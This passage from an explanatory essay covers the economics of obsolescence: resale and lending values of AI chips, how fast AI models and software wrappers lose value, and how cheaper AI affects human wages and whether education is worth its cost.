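Both sides can cite resale prices. A quality-adjusted index of used chip prices from Barkr, a firm that values chips for lenders, rose 18 per cent from July 2024 to March 2026. But according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a V100 chip from 2018 sold for $60 in March 2026, a loss of 99.4 per cent, while a 2020 A100 had lost 84 per cent. These losses average about 48 and 27 per cent a year respectively, and they speed up with age, as Whelan's model predicts for machines that owners expect to scrap. The V100s still worked, and the paper describes how to run a large language model on them.

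Few chips wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) finds that cloud companies retired three older Nvidia models after seven to nine years, none of them because the chips had stopped working. In one American research cluster, technicians replaced fewer than 1 per cent of A100s and H100s a year. But in August 2025 Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from its main programming software, much as new operating systems dropped support for old PCs.

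Separating the kinds of value, as Rajgopal recommends, resolves part of the dispute. Suppose a company bought a chip for $40,000 two years ago and is writing it off over four years. Its book value is $20,000. A newer chip might do the same work for $10,000, which makes the old one obsolete. But if the newer chip has a year-long waiting list, somebody might pay $30,000 for the old one today. Each figure is correct for a different purpose, and only the $10,000 measures technical progress.

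Lenders who accept AI chips as collateral have to guess the chips' future resale price. In August 2026, Nvidia and several financial firms announced a $500 billion plan to lend against chips. Nvidia says its best chips can earn money for up to ten years, but some banks count on only three or four, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*. The banks' caution is reasonable because a borrower is most likely to default when computing power is plentiful, which is also when used chips would be cheapest.

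### Models and programs

An AI model never wears out, so anything it loses in value is obsolescence. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model AI companies whose customers choose largely by comparing one model's ability with another's. A company that stops improving its model then loses value because its rivals carry on. Its yearly loss is

wear + (1 + *θ* × (1 − 1/*N*)) × *g*

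where *g* is the growth of the best available technology, *N* is the number of companies and *θ* measures how strongly customers prefer abler models. An extra penalty applies to a company that has fallen behind the leader.

With four companies, *θ* at 2.5 and *g* at 10 per cent, the second term comes to nearly 29 per cent. Adding the paper's 8 per cent for wear and tear of servers gives about 37 per cent, although the paper reports a total of 23 per cent. In a simulation where one company raises its research spending by half, its rivals' models lose over 40 per cent of their value a year, even though those models slowly improve. These results illustrate the mechanism but are not measurements, and nobody knows how to tell when AI has become 10 per cent more capable.

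Programs built on other companies' models face what Zhang and Zhang call the "Wrapper Trap": each new model can do by itself some of what the program used to add. If models improve by 50 per cent a year, a program that overlaps almost entirely with a model's general abilities, such as an early tool for asking questions about a document, might lose 45 per cent of its value a year unless its makers keep adding features. At the same rate of improvement, a program that relies on a hospital's private records might lose 5 per cent.

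Ordinary commercial software could lose most of its value if agents can copy it cheaply. Suppose a company spent $200 million writing an accounting program that earns $50 million a year, and agents could write a working copy for $1 million. Agents are well suited to this work because they can automatically check whether the copy gives the same results as the original. Copyright protects the original code but generally not what the program does. A rival with a copy could charge a small fraction of the price, and the original code would be worth little more than the $1 million it costs to replace.

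The company might keep many of its customers anyway. They may trust it with their records, want someone to sue if the figures are wrong, or dislike moving their data, and a copy of the code wouldn't change that. Customers who pay lower prices also gain much of what the company loses in licence fees, so when software becomes obsolete, its owners can lose money without the economy as a whole becoming poorer.

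### Whichever tool gets cheaper fastest

A tool can become obsolete while it is still improving. Suppose two tools each do a job for $100 today, and one gets 10 per cent cheaper each year while the other gets 50 per cent cheaper. After three years the first costs $73 and the second $12.50, so nearly everyone uses the second.

Hanson applies this reasoning to the economy of brain emulations in *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. He expects the cost of parallel computing, in which many processors work at once, to fall faster than the cost of computing one step at a time or of tools that aren't computers. Workplaces therefore shift towards emulated minds and parallel software. Communication becomes expensive relative to computing, so the emulations travel less and hold fewer meetings. Their wages also fall, because hardware is the main cost of an emulated worker.

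Human wages don't have to fall with the price of chips, since people can change jobs. But where AI can do a task just as well as a person, its price caps what the person can charge. A translator who could earn $20 an hour in a shop is better off there once AI pushes the rate for translation below $20. Like Whelan's computers, the translator's skill then goes out of use even though it is as good as ever.

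This also affects what is worth learning. Suppose a degree costs $200,000, including lost wages, and raises a graduate's pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At 5 per cent interest, the extra pay is worth about $343,000 today. If AI reduces the extra pay by 20 per cent every year, the total falls to $80,000 and the degree is a bad investment. A six-month course that costs $20,000 and raises pay by $8,000 a year would still be worthwhile, because the extra pay would be worth $32,000 even with the same decline.

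Skills that the virtual economy needs can become more valuable, just as land beside a substation can. An electrician who connects data centres may earn more as companies build more of them, at least until enough other people train as electricians or robots can do the wiring. But workers can't respond to obsolescence as freely as investors can. A 50-year-old translator can't sell an old skill and buy a new one the same day, as the owner of a chip can, and has fewer working years left to recover the cost of retraining.
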